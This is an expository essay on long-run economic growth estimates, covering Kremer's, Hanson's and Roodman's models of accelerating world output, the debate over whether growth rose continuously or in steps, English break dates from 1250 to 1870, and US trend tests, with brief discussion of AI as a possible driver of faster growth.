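A population total doesn't show that people have grown richer, mostly since 1800, so later forecasters turned to gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, GWP rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Its growth rate also rose. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), it first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

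Everyone in this debate accepts that the world economy grows far faster now than it did in antiquity. They disagree about whether the growth rate rose continuously as the economy got bigger, or stayed steady for a few long eras separated by jumps such as the coming of farming and the industrial revolution.

### What the early figures consist of

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economic historians multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400, a conventional allowance for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so nearly all the early growth in the series is population growth.

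The usual population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. From 200 BCE onwards they could draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, but for earlier dates they had to infer numbers from archaeology, and they half-jokingly admitted to occasional guessing. Rival estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak confirmation because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. A database for climate modelling puts the margin of error at 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

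The income figures are even less reliable. In 1995, Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person went back only to 1820, as the economist Brad DeLong recounts on Equitable Growth. DeLong had noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher. He assumed the same was true in antiquity and inferred ancient incomes from ancient population growth, so these incomes add no information to the population figures. Maddison later published his own estimates for earlier dates, in which income fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas DeLong's method had it rising from $404 to $494.

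Roodman relied on Maddison's estimates and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death. Income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, but historians think that Europe's survivors became better off.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic mechanism for the population hyperbola of 1960. An idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces new ideas twice as fast. The level of technology, A, then grows at a rate proportional to the population, p:

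growth rate of A = g·p

Here g is research output per person. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. On a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, so income per person is A·p^(α − 1). To keep that constant, population has to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If land earns a third of output, α is two-thirds and population grows three times as fast as technology. Putting the two assumptions together gives

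growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α).

The growth rate is proportional to the level, which means that B, the power of the level to which growth is proportional, equals 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990. In the simplest regression, the percentage growth rate of population is 0.524 times the population in billions, with an intercept close to zero and an R² of 0.92. The predicted growth rates are 0.22% a year for 1500, 0.85% for 1900 and 2.3% for 1980, compared with 0.25%, 0.83% and 1.8% in the data. When Kremer let the exponent on population vary, the estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data stopped in 1960. He advised readers to treat these estimates with caution.

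Despite its high R², the regression fits the ancient world poorly. For the five centuries after 1000 BCE, it gives growth of about 0.02% a year, while the figure in Kremer's table is 0.14%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point has little effect on the R² because the last observations are near 2%. In the same table, the world's population more than tripled in the thousand years before the year 1 but grew by only a little over half in the thousand years after it, so growth slowed if the estimates are reliable.

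Kremer also reported that, for some settings, a variable rising exponentially with the calendar year could entirely replace population as the explanation for growth. The series can't show whether growth rose because there were more people or because of something else that rose over the same period. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar, roughly linear relation between size and growth in DeLong's figures for world output, but this is hardly separate evidence, since DeLong started from the same population figures.

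His best evidence for the mechanism came from outside the series. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, whose people lacked even boomerangs and bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. The four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. This supports the link between population and invention, but is little help in determining whether growth was proportional to population or only loosely related to it.

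### Eras of steady growth

The economist Robin Hanson fitted the same sort of data with a series of steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses DeLong's series, with different figures for prehistory, and extends it back to two million BCE. In the simplest version, world output is a sum of four exponentials. The fast-growing ones start out so small that they are invisible in the total for thousands of years, until each in turn overtakes the rest. Hanson preferred a version with only three growth modes and an extra parameter that sets how abruptly each gives way to the next.

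| Mode | Doubling time, four modes | Largest part of output from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four-mode model and 1.7% for the three-mode model, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each of the mode models has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. Hanson also admits that the mode with a 58-year doubling time seems to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum of exponentials to fit.

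If there have been several growth modes, there may be another. Hanson used the past jumps between modes to estimate the next one. In the three-mode model, doubling times shrank by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each change, counting an earlier era in which animal brains slowly grew. Applying those factors to the current doubling time of 6.3 years gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the next jump is much less certain. Estimates run from 1963, which had already passed when he wrote, to 2162, depending on the version and on which past mode the current one resembles. The final version, Hanson (2000), asked whether a long enough view of history could justify the high share prices of the day. In a later restatement, Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, the new mode arrives within a century or so and the economy doubles every month or faster.

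Hanson tried the models on data up to 1900. The four-mode model forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred three-mode model forecast only 22-fold. Since 2000, both have overestimated growth. The four-mode model implies that output doubles every 15 years. In the three-mode model, the farming and industrial modes carry equal weight in 2020, so growth that year should be the average of their two rates, about 5.7%. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, growing 3.7% a year.

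### A random process that tends to accelerate

Roodman went back to continuous acceleration but added chance. The paper dates from 2020, and he posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. A companion essay, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explains it without the equations. Over a short time dt, output Y changes by

dY = (s·Y^(1 + B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1 + B)) dW.

Dividing by Y turns this into a growth rate, in which s·Y^B is growth from reinvestment. The constant δ is a steady gain or loss, and its estimated value is very slightly negative, as it might be if societies gradually forgot things. The last term is a new random shock at every instant, and σ sets its size. A lucky shock raises output, which raises later growth, so inventing the wheel a thousand years early would speed up all of later history.

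Roodman then replaces Y with X = Y^(−B), much as in the derivation of the finite date for population, so that infinite output becomes X = 0. X follows a random process that William Feller, the critic of the logistic law, analysed in 1951 and that financial economists also use. Exact formulas give the probability of every future value of X, and Roodman uses them to choose the four parameters that make each observation as likely as possible given the one before it. The method works with unevenly spaced data, which it must do here because the gaps between observations range from 5,000 years at the start of the series to nine years at the end.

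For GWP since 10,000 BCE, the estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. If the world economy is growing at 3% a year, there are no shocks, and the tiny δ is ignored, output in the formula becomes infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Growth would reach 6% halfway through that period and 30% about six years before its end, when output would be about 66 times its starting level.

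In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. If the model is run from 2019 and its four parameters never change, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The predicted date varies with the data used to fit the model.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE (Roodman's preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
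| The same, with early figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's figures, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

With data to 2000, the forecast date for infinite output was 31 years away, and with data to 2019 it was still 28 years away, so the date receded almost as fast as time passed. The choice of series matters even more, because population and output were nearly the same series until 1800 but give dates more than a century apart. The method breaks down for output per person, where the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of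 the world population*, found the same date for population and output, 2052, within ten years either way. Roodman's results suggest that this agreement depends heavily on the choice of model.

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Roodman chose the parameters to fit this series, which naturally puts it near the middle of the simulations. The simulations also vary widely. Among the 20 he plotted, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in some others.

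When the model is fitted to the longest version of the series, with the annual figures after 1950, losses outweigh reinvestment if world output is below about $80 million. The estimate for one million BCE is $50 million, so the model implies about a 98% chance that our ancestors' economy would never have taken off. Roodman allows that they may have been very lucky or that the model may be wrong for that era.

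Roodman's defence of the hyperbola is partly theoretical. Suppose an economy has one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skills, produces one unit of output, and invests enough over a generation to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, each stock now grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36. Standard textbook models avoid this acceleration because they assume that technology grows at a constant rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman infers that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. He doesn't expect infinite output, though. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He reads the hyperbola's infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse.

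### The industrial revolution and the slowdown since 1960

For a stricter test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. He did this for 14 observations between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, their percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. World output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the predictions based on data up to 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included some industrial growth. Under the model, three such results in a row should happen about once in a thousand tries. The four observations since 1990 were all low in their predicted ranges.

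Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, also fitted hyperbolas to world and regional output, looked for takeoffs from stagnation to growth, and found none. But a curve can fit the whole series well and still miss three consecutive observations in the same direction. Roodman's test is therefore the better guide to whether the nineteenth century broke with the past, and he concluded that it did.

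The slowdown is easiest to see in the growth rates. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, about 3% in the 1990s and 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. A hyperbola with Roodman's B that reaches infinity in 2047 grows by 2.1% in 1960, 3.2% in 1990 and 6.5% in 2019. The world economy was therefore growing more than twice as fast as the curve in the 1960s, but about half as fast by 2019.

This also explains why the worked example gave 61 years when Roodman's date was only 28 years away. His model calculates growth from the level of output, not from its recent growth rate. Starting from 3% growth in 2019 and keeping B at 0.55 would give infinite output in about 2080. Six decades of falling or flat growth affect Roodman's date only by lowering the estimate of B and the forecast's starting level of output.

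Davidson attributes the slowdown to smaller families. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. Capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating, so output per person settled into steady growth of about 2% a year. The change came later in the world as a whole. On this account, Roodman's equation describes a feedback loop that no longer operates.

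Davidson, who was trying to judge whether world growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100, still gave the long series some weight. Growth has risen enormously before, and he doesn't think 120 years of steady growth are enough to rule out another rise. He relies more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he looks. The economists in the survey he cites gave the long record little or no weight. On average, they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year to 2100, and each saw at least a 90% chance that this growth rate would stay below 5%. But they were shown only twentieth-century growth rates and were not asked about extreme outcomes.

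Davidson takes explosive growth seriously mainly because AI could restore the feedback loop. If machines could do the work of researchers, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas. A series of world output since 10,000 BCE contains no evidence on whether machines can do that work. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* likewise advises against using the model to date the arrival of transformative AI (TAI). It presents the model as useful mainly for answering people who say that such a change would be unprecedented.

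### Whether B is 1, or only above 0

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-run risks of AI, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Archaeological estimates, such as those that infer past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, tended to show separate bursts of growth in different regions, which researchers usually link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that almost nothing shows this rise continued an older trend, and a single transition fits the evidence at least as well.

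Changing a single population estimate can reverse the older trend. In Kremer's table, the world's population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. This is growth of about 0.037% a year, followed by 0.061%. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher and well inside the 75% margin, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slows instead of accelerating. Roodman's robustness checks do not address this problem, because they raise or lower all the early figures together and so do not test what happens if one figure is wrong and its neighbours are right.

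Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, or B = 1. In the discussion that followed, Roodman replied that the test should instead be whether B is above 0, because any positive value makes growth accelerate and output reach infinity at a finite date. His own estimate of B was only 0.55, so an argument against B = 1 might refute Kremer without ruling out a singularity.

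He was right about the algebra, but the early data don't settle even whether B is above 0. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1, but it includes both 0, which means plain exponential growth, and many values that would lead to an infinity. Most of the evidence that B is above 0 comes from the last few centuries, and a one-off transition would produce the same pattern.

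The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 were too poor to use, but thought this changed little. He argued that a series of steps has many more parameters than a hyperbola, so it should have to fit the data much better to be equally credible. Instead, it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best, because growth rose gradually in those centuries. He also argued that people believe in separate revolutions largely because of historical folklore, and that it would be inconsistent for Garfinkel to reject the population figures as guesswork but accept the folklore.

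Garfinkel answered that a real transition could easily spread over several centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had raised population after 1500 in a way that might never recur. He also thought a change of growth regime was plausible, because farming by hand and animal power was different enough from industry powered by fossil fuels. This seems a fair reply, though a step that takes several centuries is hard to tell from a smooth curve. Better records for a single country, such as England, can give a more precise date for the change than the world total can.

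By the end, the two sides held similar views. Roodman said that growth might well come in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. Holden Karnofsky had relied on this history to argue that the present century could be the most important ever. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls it a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

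### Two transitions are too few

A series of steps can look like a hyperbola, as it does in Hanson's three-mode model. Output doubled about 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then rose by a factor of 2^7.9. It doubled about 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate then rose by a factor of 2^7.2. Dividing each exponent by the number of doublings before it gives 0.89 and 0.95, so the steps lie close to a hyperbola with B around 0.9. A hyperbola fitted to widely spaced observations would have a similar B whether or not the growth rate had risen within any era.

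The two readings imply different patterns of growth within an era. If growth followed a hyperbola, it should have risen steadily through the thousands of years of farming, whereas if it rose in steps, it should have stayed flat over that period. But changing one figure for those years can reverse the answer. The industrial era has good data, and growth within it has not kept rising, which counts against a simple hyperbola. However, this is only one era, and someone who favors the hyperbola can attribute the result to falling birth rates.

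Treating the history as a series of steps would not settle the forecast. Roodman pointed out that if every growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and output doubles far faster in each mode than in the last, the modes shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit before a finite date. The steps would then also imply infinite output by that date. The forecast depends on whether there will be a third jump, and the two past jumps don't show whether one is possible.

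Even if a third jump is certain, we can predict very little about its size or timing from two examples. Suppose the exponents of the two known speed-ups, 2^7.9 and 2^7.2, are random draws from a normal distribution. A 90% prediction interval for the next speed-up then runs from 2^3.7 to 2^11.4. Starting from Hanson's 6.3 years, the new doubling time could be anything from about six months to less than a day. The same calculation for timing puts the next jump after between 1 and 15 doublings of output in the industrial era. By Hanson's count, output had already doubled more than nine times by 2000, so the next jump could be overdue or about a century away.

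## England from 1250 to 1870: dating the start of modern growth

England has far better early records than the world as a whole. Economic historians have records of builders' wages from the thirteenth century, fairly reliable population figures from 1540, and an estimate of GDP for every year since 1270. They mostly agree that growth was slow or absent in the late Middle Ages and that output per person was growing by about 1% a year by the mid-nineteenth century. But the dates they propose for upward breaks in growth range from 1446 to 1853.

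### How the take-off flattened

In a review of *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, the 1962 book by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, Harley explains the origin of the standard picture of a sharp take-off. Earlier historians had usually dated the start of growth to the 1760s and 1770s, but Deane and Cole found accelerations in the 1740s and in the last two decades of the eighteenth century.

Few people recorded output in the eighteenth century, so Deane and Cole estimated it from other data. They used population for the trend in farming and most services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700, and the sum of imports and exports for the larger manufacturing industries. Their index therefore accelerates in the 1740s because population did, and in the 1780s because foreign trade did. They then explained growth by population and trade, which Harley considered nearly circular.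 Their manufacturing index also conflicted with their own evidence on particular industries. It more than doubled between 1770 and 1800, while textile output grew by only a third.

An older index of industrial production exaggerated growth for a different reason, which Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) explain in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*. The index covered only 56% of industry and scaled up the weights of those industries to represent the rest. This in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron, from about 6% each to 12%. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew about 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold. If the output of all other industries doubled, total industrial output grew 3.4-fold with the correct weights and 4.8-fold with the doubled ones.

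Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley corrected these errors in the 1980s and early 1990s and found much slower growth. Later estimates mostly confirmed theirs. Crafts (2019) shows this in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, which compares figures from the early 1980s, based on Deane and Cole, with modern ones, all in percent a year.

| Period | GDP | Labour productivity | TFP |
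|---|---|---|---|
| *Older figures* | | | |
| 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| *Modern figures* | | | |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |

In the older figures, TFP growth rises by 1.1 percentage points after 1800. The revised figures lower growth in 1801–1830 by the same amount, which removes the whole increase. Slow growth in the age of steam is plausible because the new techniques affected only a small part of the economy. Crafts estimates that steam contributed less than 0.02 percentage points to yearly productivity growth before 1830. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021) describes a gradual acceleration and rejects the idea of a take-off.

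The modern figures also have weaknesses. Crafts regards the estimates of hours worked as unreliable, and an alternative set would imply that labour productivity fell between 1760 and 1800. Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimate GDP from physical quantities where they can, such as grain yields, livestock numbers, tons of bar iron, and new book titles as a measure of printing. They had no such measure for domestic service, so they assumed that its output grew in line with population, which rules out any gain per person there.

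### Break dates that change with the series

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *English Economic Growth*, carry the annual estimates back to 1270. They find that output per person grew by 0.20% a year from then until 1700, mostly during the Black Death, which reached England in 1348, and in the late seventeenth century. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extend the estimates to 1913, treat them as reliable, and look for breaks in the series.

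They describe the logarithm of each series as a trend made of straight segments, plus deviations that fade within a few years. They chose the break dates by eye, starting from the historical account that came with the data, and then checked whether nearby dates fitted better. They did not use existing computer methods for finding several unknown breaks because they thought these were not yet dependable for this kind of data. Their results from 1353 onwards are as follows.

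| Series | Trend growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 0.03 to 1663, 0.84 to 1707, 0.27 to 1822, then 1.03 |
| Industrial output per person | 0.15 to 1663, 0.63 to 1822, then 1.62 |
| Total GDP | −0.15 to 1476, 0.60 to 1781, then 2.04 |
| Total industrial output | −0.20 to 1446, 0.67 to 1781, then 2.66 |

Total GDP and GDP per person come from the same data and differ only by population, but the two series have no breaks in common. Total GDP grows by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 with no break in 1663, so if GDP per person sped up in 1663, population growth must have slowed. The rates in the table imply that it fell from about 0.6% a year to slightly below zero. In 1781 total GDP sped up, but so did population growth, and trend growth in GDP per person didn't rise until 1822.

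The choice of breaks also affects whether the economy appears to recover from shocks. Crafts and Mills find that GDP per person looks like a random walk when they test the whole period after 1663, but looks trend-stationary within each segment when they split the period at 1707 and 1822. They take this as support for the breaks. But the tests treat the dates as given, and placing breaks where the series seems to bend makes it appear to follow its trend more closely than it really does.

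### Wages, plague and productivity

Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) depend on population as well as technology, which complicates their use as a measure of progress. They still seem a simpler guide than GDP, because people wrote wages down at the time. English real wages rose strongly between about 1300 and 1450 because plague had halved the population, rather than because technology had advanced rapidly. Each survivor had more land, so an extra worker added more to the harvest and employers had to pay more. Wages then fell for a century and a half as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels.

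Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use this history to separate deaths from progress. In their simplest model, land is fixed and employers pay workers what an extra worker produces, so that

log W = constant + log A − α log L.

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity (TFP) and L is the amount of labour, which they take to be proportional to population. The constant α measures how far wages fall when labour becomes more plentiful. They estimate α at 0.70 by dividing the rise in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the fall in log population, assuming that the Black Death outweighed everything else that happened in those years. They skip the 1350s because a law passed in 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level.

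If α is 0.70, halving the population multiplies wages by 2^0.70, or about 1.62, even if productivity stays the same. Bouscasse and colleagues recover productivity by adding α log L to log W, where L is population and W is the wage. Halving the population raises log W by 0.49 and lowers α log L by 0.49, so the sum doesn't change. The wage series alone would show a gain of 62%. Spread over 150 years, that is 0.3% a year, which is faster than the productivity growth they find between 1600 and 1800.

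The actual wage data are even more misleading. Builders' daily wages rose by 161% between the 1270s and the 1440s, but people worked fewer days, so yearly incomes rose by 70%. Crafts and Mills put the lasting gain in GDP per person from the Black Death at only 36%. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, doubt that such day wages were representative of the late medieval economy.

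Wages can also understate productivity growth. Between 1730 and 1800 they fell slightly, although productivity was growing, because a fast-growing population held them down.

Taking population into account, estimated productivity growth is zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810. The rate after 1810 depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Before 1600, % a decade | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
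|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With land also becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Population grew rapidly after 1760, yet wages eventually rose. If land still limited production as much as it had in the Middle Ages, only an enormous gain in productivity could explain this. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that coal had made land less of a constraint. Energy had come mainly from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which need a lot of land. By 1850 England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy as in 1700, and nearly all the increase came from coal. In the researchers' preferred model, the importance of land falls by about half between 1760 and 1860, which leaves much less growth for productivity to explain.

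But the steam engine is a new technology, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether its effect counts as productivity or as a change in the structure of the economy depends on how detailed the model is. The 5% is therefore not a straightforward measure of how fast technology advanced. The 95% ranges for the last two periods in the preferred model also overlap, at 1% to 4% and 3% to 8%.

The growth estimates also shrank in successive versions of the paper, though the starting date stayed at 1600. The first version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), estimated growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810. The 2023 version (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2023) estimated 3% from 1600 to 1760 and 6% from 1770, and the published article (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates 2% from 1600.

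The estimated start date of 1600 is uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues allow one break in growth between 1550 and 1800 and calculate the probability that it fell in each decade. In the simplest model, 1600 is the most likely date, but the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 60%. The probability that it began before 1680 is 73%, which leaves about one chance in four that it began in 1680 or later. This matters because an influential theory credits modern growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and property rights. The richer models favour 1600 more strongly. The researchers fixed the 1810 break in advance to represent the industrial revolution, so it is not a finding.

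An estimate of zero growth before 1600 doesn't rule out a very slow acceleration. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. The 95% range for England before 1600 runs from −1% to 1% or 2%, depending on the model, so three and a half centuries of data aren't enough to distinguish stagnation from the slow growth in Kremer's theory.

### Why the dates disagree

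Some of the disagreement comes from the data. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated English productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They traced part of the gap to an error in Clark's 2010 series that made productivity drop by about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s, enough to cancel more than a century of growth at 2% a decade.

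The choice of variable matters at least as much. Productivity growth could have begun around 1600 but not shown up in GDP per person until the 1660s, because a growing population absorbed the gains until then. In that case, both dates would describe the same development. Longer working years also complicate the comparison, since people worked more days in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries than in the fifteenth. More work raises GDP per person without any improvement in technique, so correcting for it lowers estimates of productivity growth based on output. The same correction raises estimates based on wages, because wages held up even though labour was more plentiful. With one series for days worked, the wage-based estimate for 1600–1800 rises from 2% a decade to 3%.

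Even so, the two approaches give similar rates of TFP growth, so the pace of progress is less disputed than the dates. Crafts's figures, which are based on output, are 0.15% a year for 1700–1760 and 0.46% for 1830–1856. Bouscasse and colleagues, using wages and population, get 0.2% before 1800 and 0.5% after 1810.

Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the assumed shape of the trend. Greasley and colleagues, whom Crafts and Mills cite, allowed exactly two breaks between 1270 and 2011 and placed them at 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills also tried a smooth trend whose growth rate can change a little every year. The resulting growth estimates have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, too large to show that any period grew faster than another. With straight segments, the range for annual growth in GDP per person after 1822 is only 0.97% to 1.09%, but nearly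 all this precision comes from assuming that growth was constant within each segment.

For total GDP and total industrial output after 1781, Crafts and Mills prefer a curve to straight segments. On this curve, growth rises to a peak of 2.27% a year in 1857 for GDP and 2.99% in 1842 for industry, then falls. In Crafts's figures, labour productivity growth also falls by about half, from 2.06% a year in 1856–1873 to 1.06% in 1873–1913. England's growth rate rose over about two centuries, as Garfinkel thought a transition could, and then stopped rising.

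### What an observer could have known in 1800 or 1830

In 1800 nobody could look up the growth of national output. Britain held its first census in 1801, taxed incomes from 1799 to 1815 and again from 1842, and had no good figures on occupations before 1841. The first annual GDP series for 1700–1870 appeared in 2010.

An observer in 1800 could follow customs and excise returns, prices and wages. Recorded trade was accelerating and cotton was booming, so the observer could have inferred much the same take-off that Deane and Cole later described. But wages pointed to seventy years of stagnation, which seemed to support the theory Malthus had published in 1798.

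Modern data would have helped an observer in 1800 see that total output was growing faster. Crafts and Mills's estimated equations imply that GDP typically strays about 7% from its trend. Output grew by 1.48% a year between 1780 and 1800, against an earlier trend of 0.60%, so by 1800 it would have been nearly 20% above the old path, which is too large a gap to dismiss as noise. But about two-thirds of the growth in that period came from more hours of work.

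Even perfect modern data on output per person would have shown little sign of faster growth by 1830. The trend steepened in 1822, and eight years later the new path was only 6% above the old one, less than a typical deviation. The gap would not have reached twice the typical deviation until about 1840. The wait may have been somewhat shorter, because recessions tended to become milder after about 1670. *British business cycles, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding.

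On the smooth trend, growth in GDP per person stays more than one standard error above zero from 1830 onwards, but never reaches two standard errors. By the same weak standard, the years 1347 to 1352 also count as a period of growth, because the plague reduced the population faster than it reduced output. Crafts and Mills think the smooth trend makes nineteenth-century growth look too uncertain, and prefer their straight segments. But they had ninety years of data on the segment that began in 1822, while an observer in 1830 would have had only eight.

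## US output per person since 1870: steady trend, random walk or broken trend

The American series begins at around the time England's growth rate levelled off, after rising for about two centuries. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, and on a logarithmic scale it stays very close to a straight line. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) imagines an economist in 1929 who fits a constant growth rate to the data from 1880 onwards and extends the line to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high, despite the Great Depression and a world war in between.

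Whether forecasters should keep extending the trend line depends on what output does after a shock. It may return to the old line (a steady trend), stay wherever the shock left it (a random walk), or return to the line after ordinary recessions until an exceptional event moves the line itself (a broken trend).

### What the Dallas Fed's scenarios assume

Wynne and Derr's June 2025 chart extends the line to 2050. It has circulated widely among investors and policy analysts, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. The chart's baseline continues the historical growth rate, which would make output per person 63% higher in 2050 than in 2024. In the scenario with a small lift from AI, annual productivity growth is 0.3 percentage points higher for ten years. Output per person ends up about 3%, or a few thousand dollars, above the baseline.

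The past data support only the baseline. The 0.3 points are the bottom of the Goldman Sachs range, and the singularity and human extinction lines come from arguments about machine intelligence. The long series offers some indirect evidence about AI, because growth kept roughly the same average through electrification, the internal combustion engine and computers, which seemed at least as important to people then as AI does now. So a major technology can spread through the economy without visibly raising the growth rate. But nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without those inventions, and they may be the reason growth stayed at 1.9%.

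Drawing the baseline as a single line understates its uncertainty. If output per person is a random walk with yearly shocks of 2.4%, the post-war figure from Müller and Watson, the 90% range after 26 years runs from 1.33 to 1.99 times the 2024 level. The baseline is 1.63 times that level and the AI boost raises it to 1.68, a very small difference compared with the width of the range. The range would be much narrower if output always returned to a fixed trend line.

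### Testing for a random walk

Until the early 1980s, most economists treated recessions as temporary departures from a steady trend. Nelson and Plosser (1982) tested this assumption in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, using 14 annual American series that ended in 1970, including output, employment, wages and prices. They could not reject a random walk in 13 of them.

Tests of this kind start from the gap between the logarithm of output and its trend line. In the simplest version,

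this year's gap = ρ × last year's gap + a new shock.

If ρ is 0.8, about a third of a gap remains after five years and a tenth after ten. If ρ is 1, gaps don't tend to close. This is the random walk with drift, and economists named the dispute after its "unit root", the value of 1. The usual test, which the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed, estimates ρ, subtracts 1 and divides by the standard error. A strongly negative result counts against a random walk.

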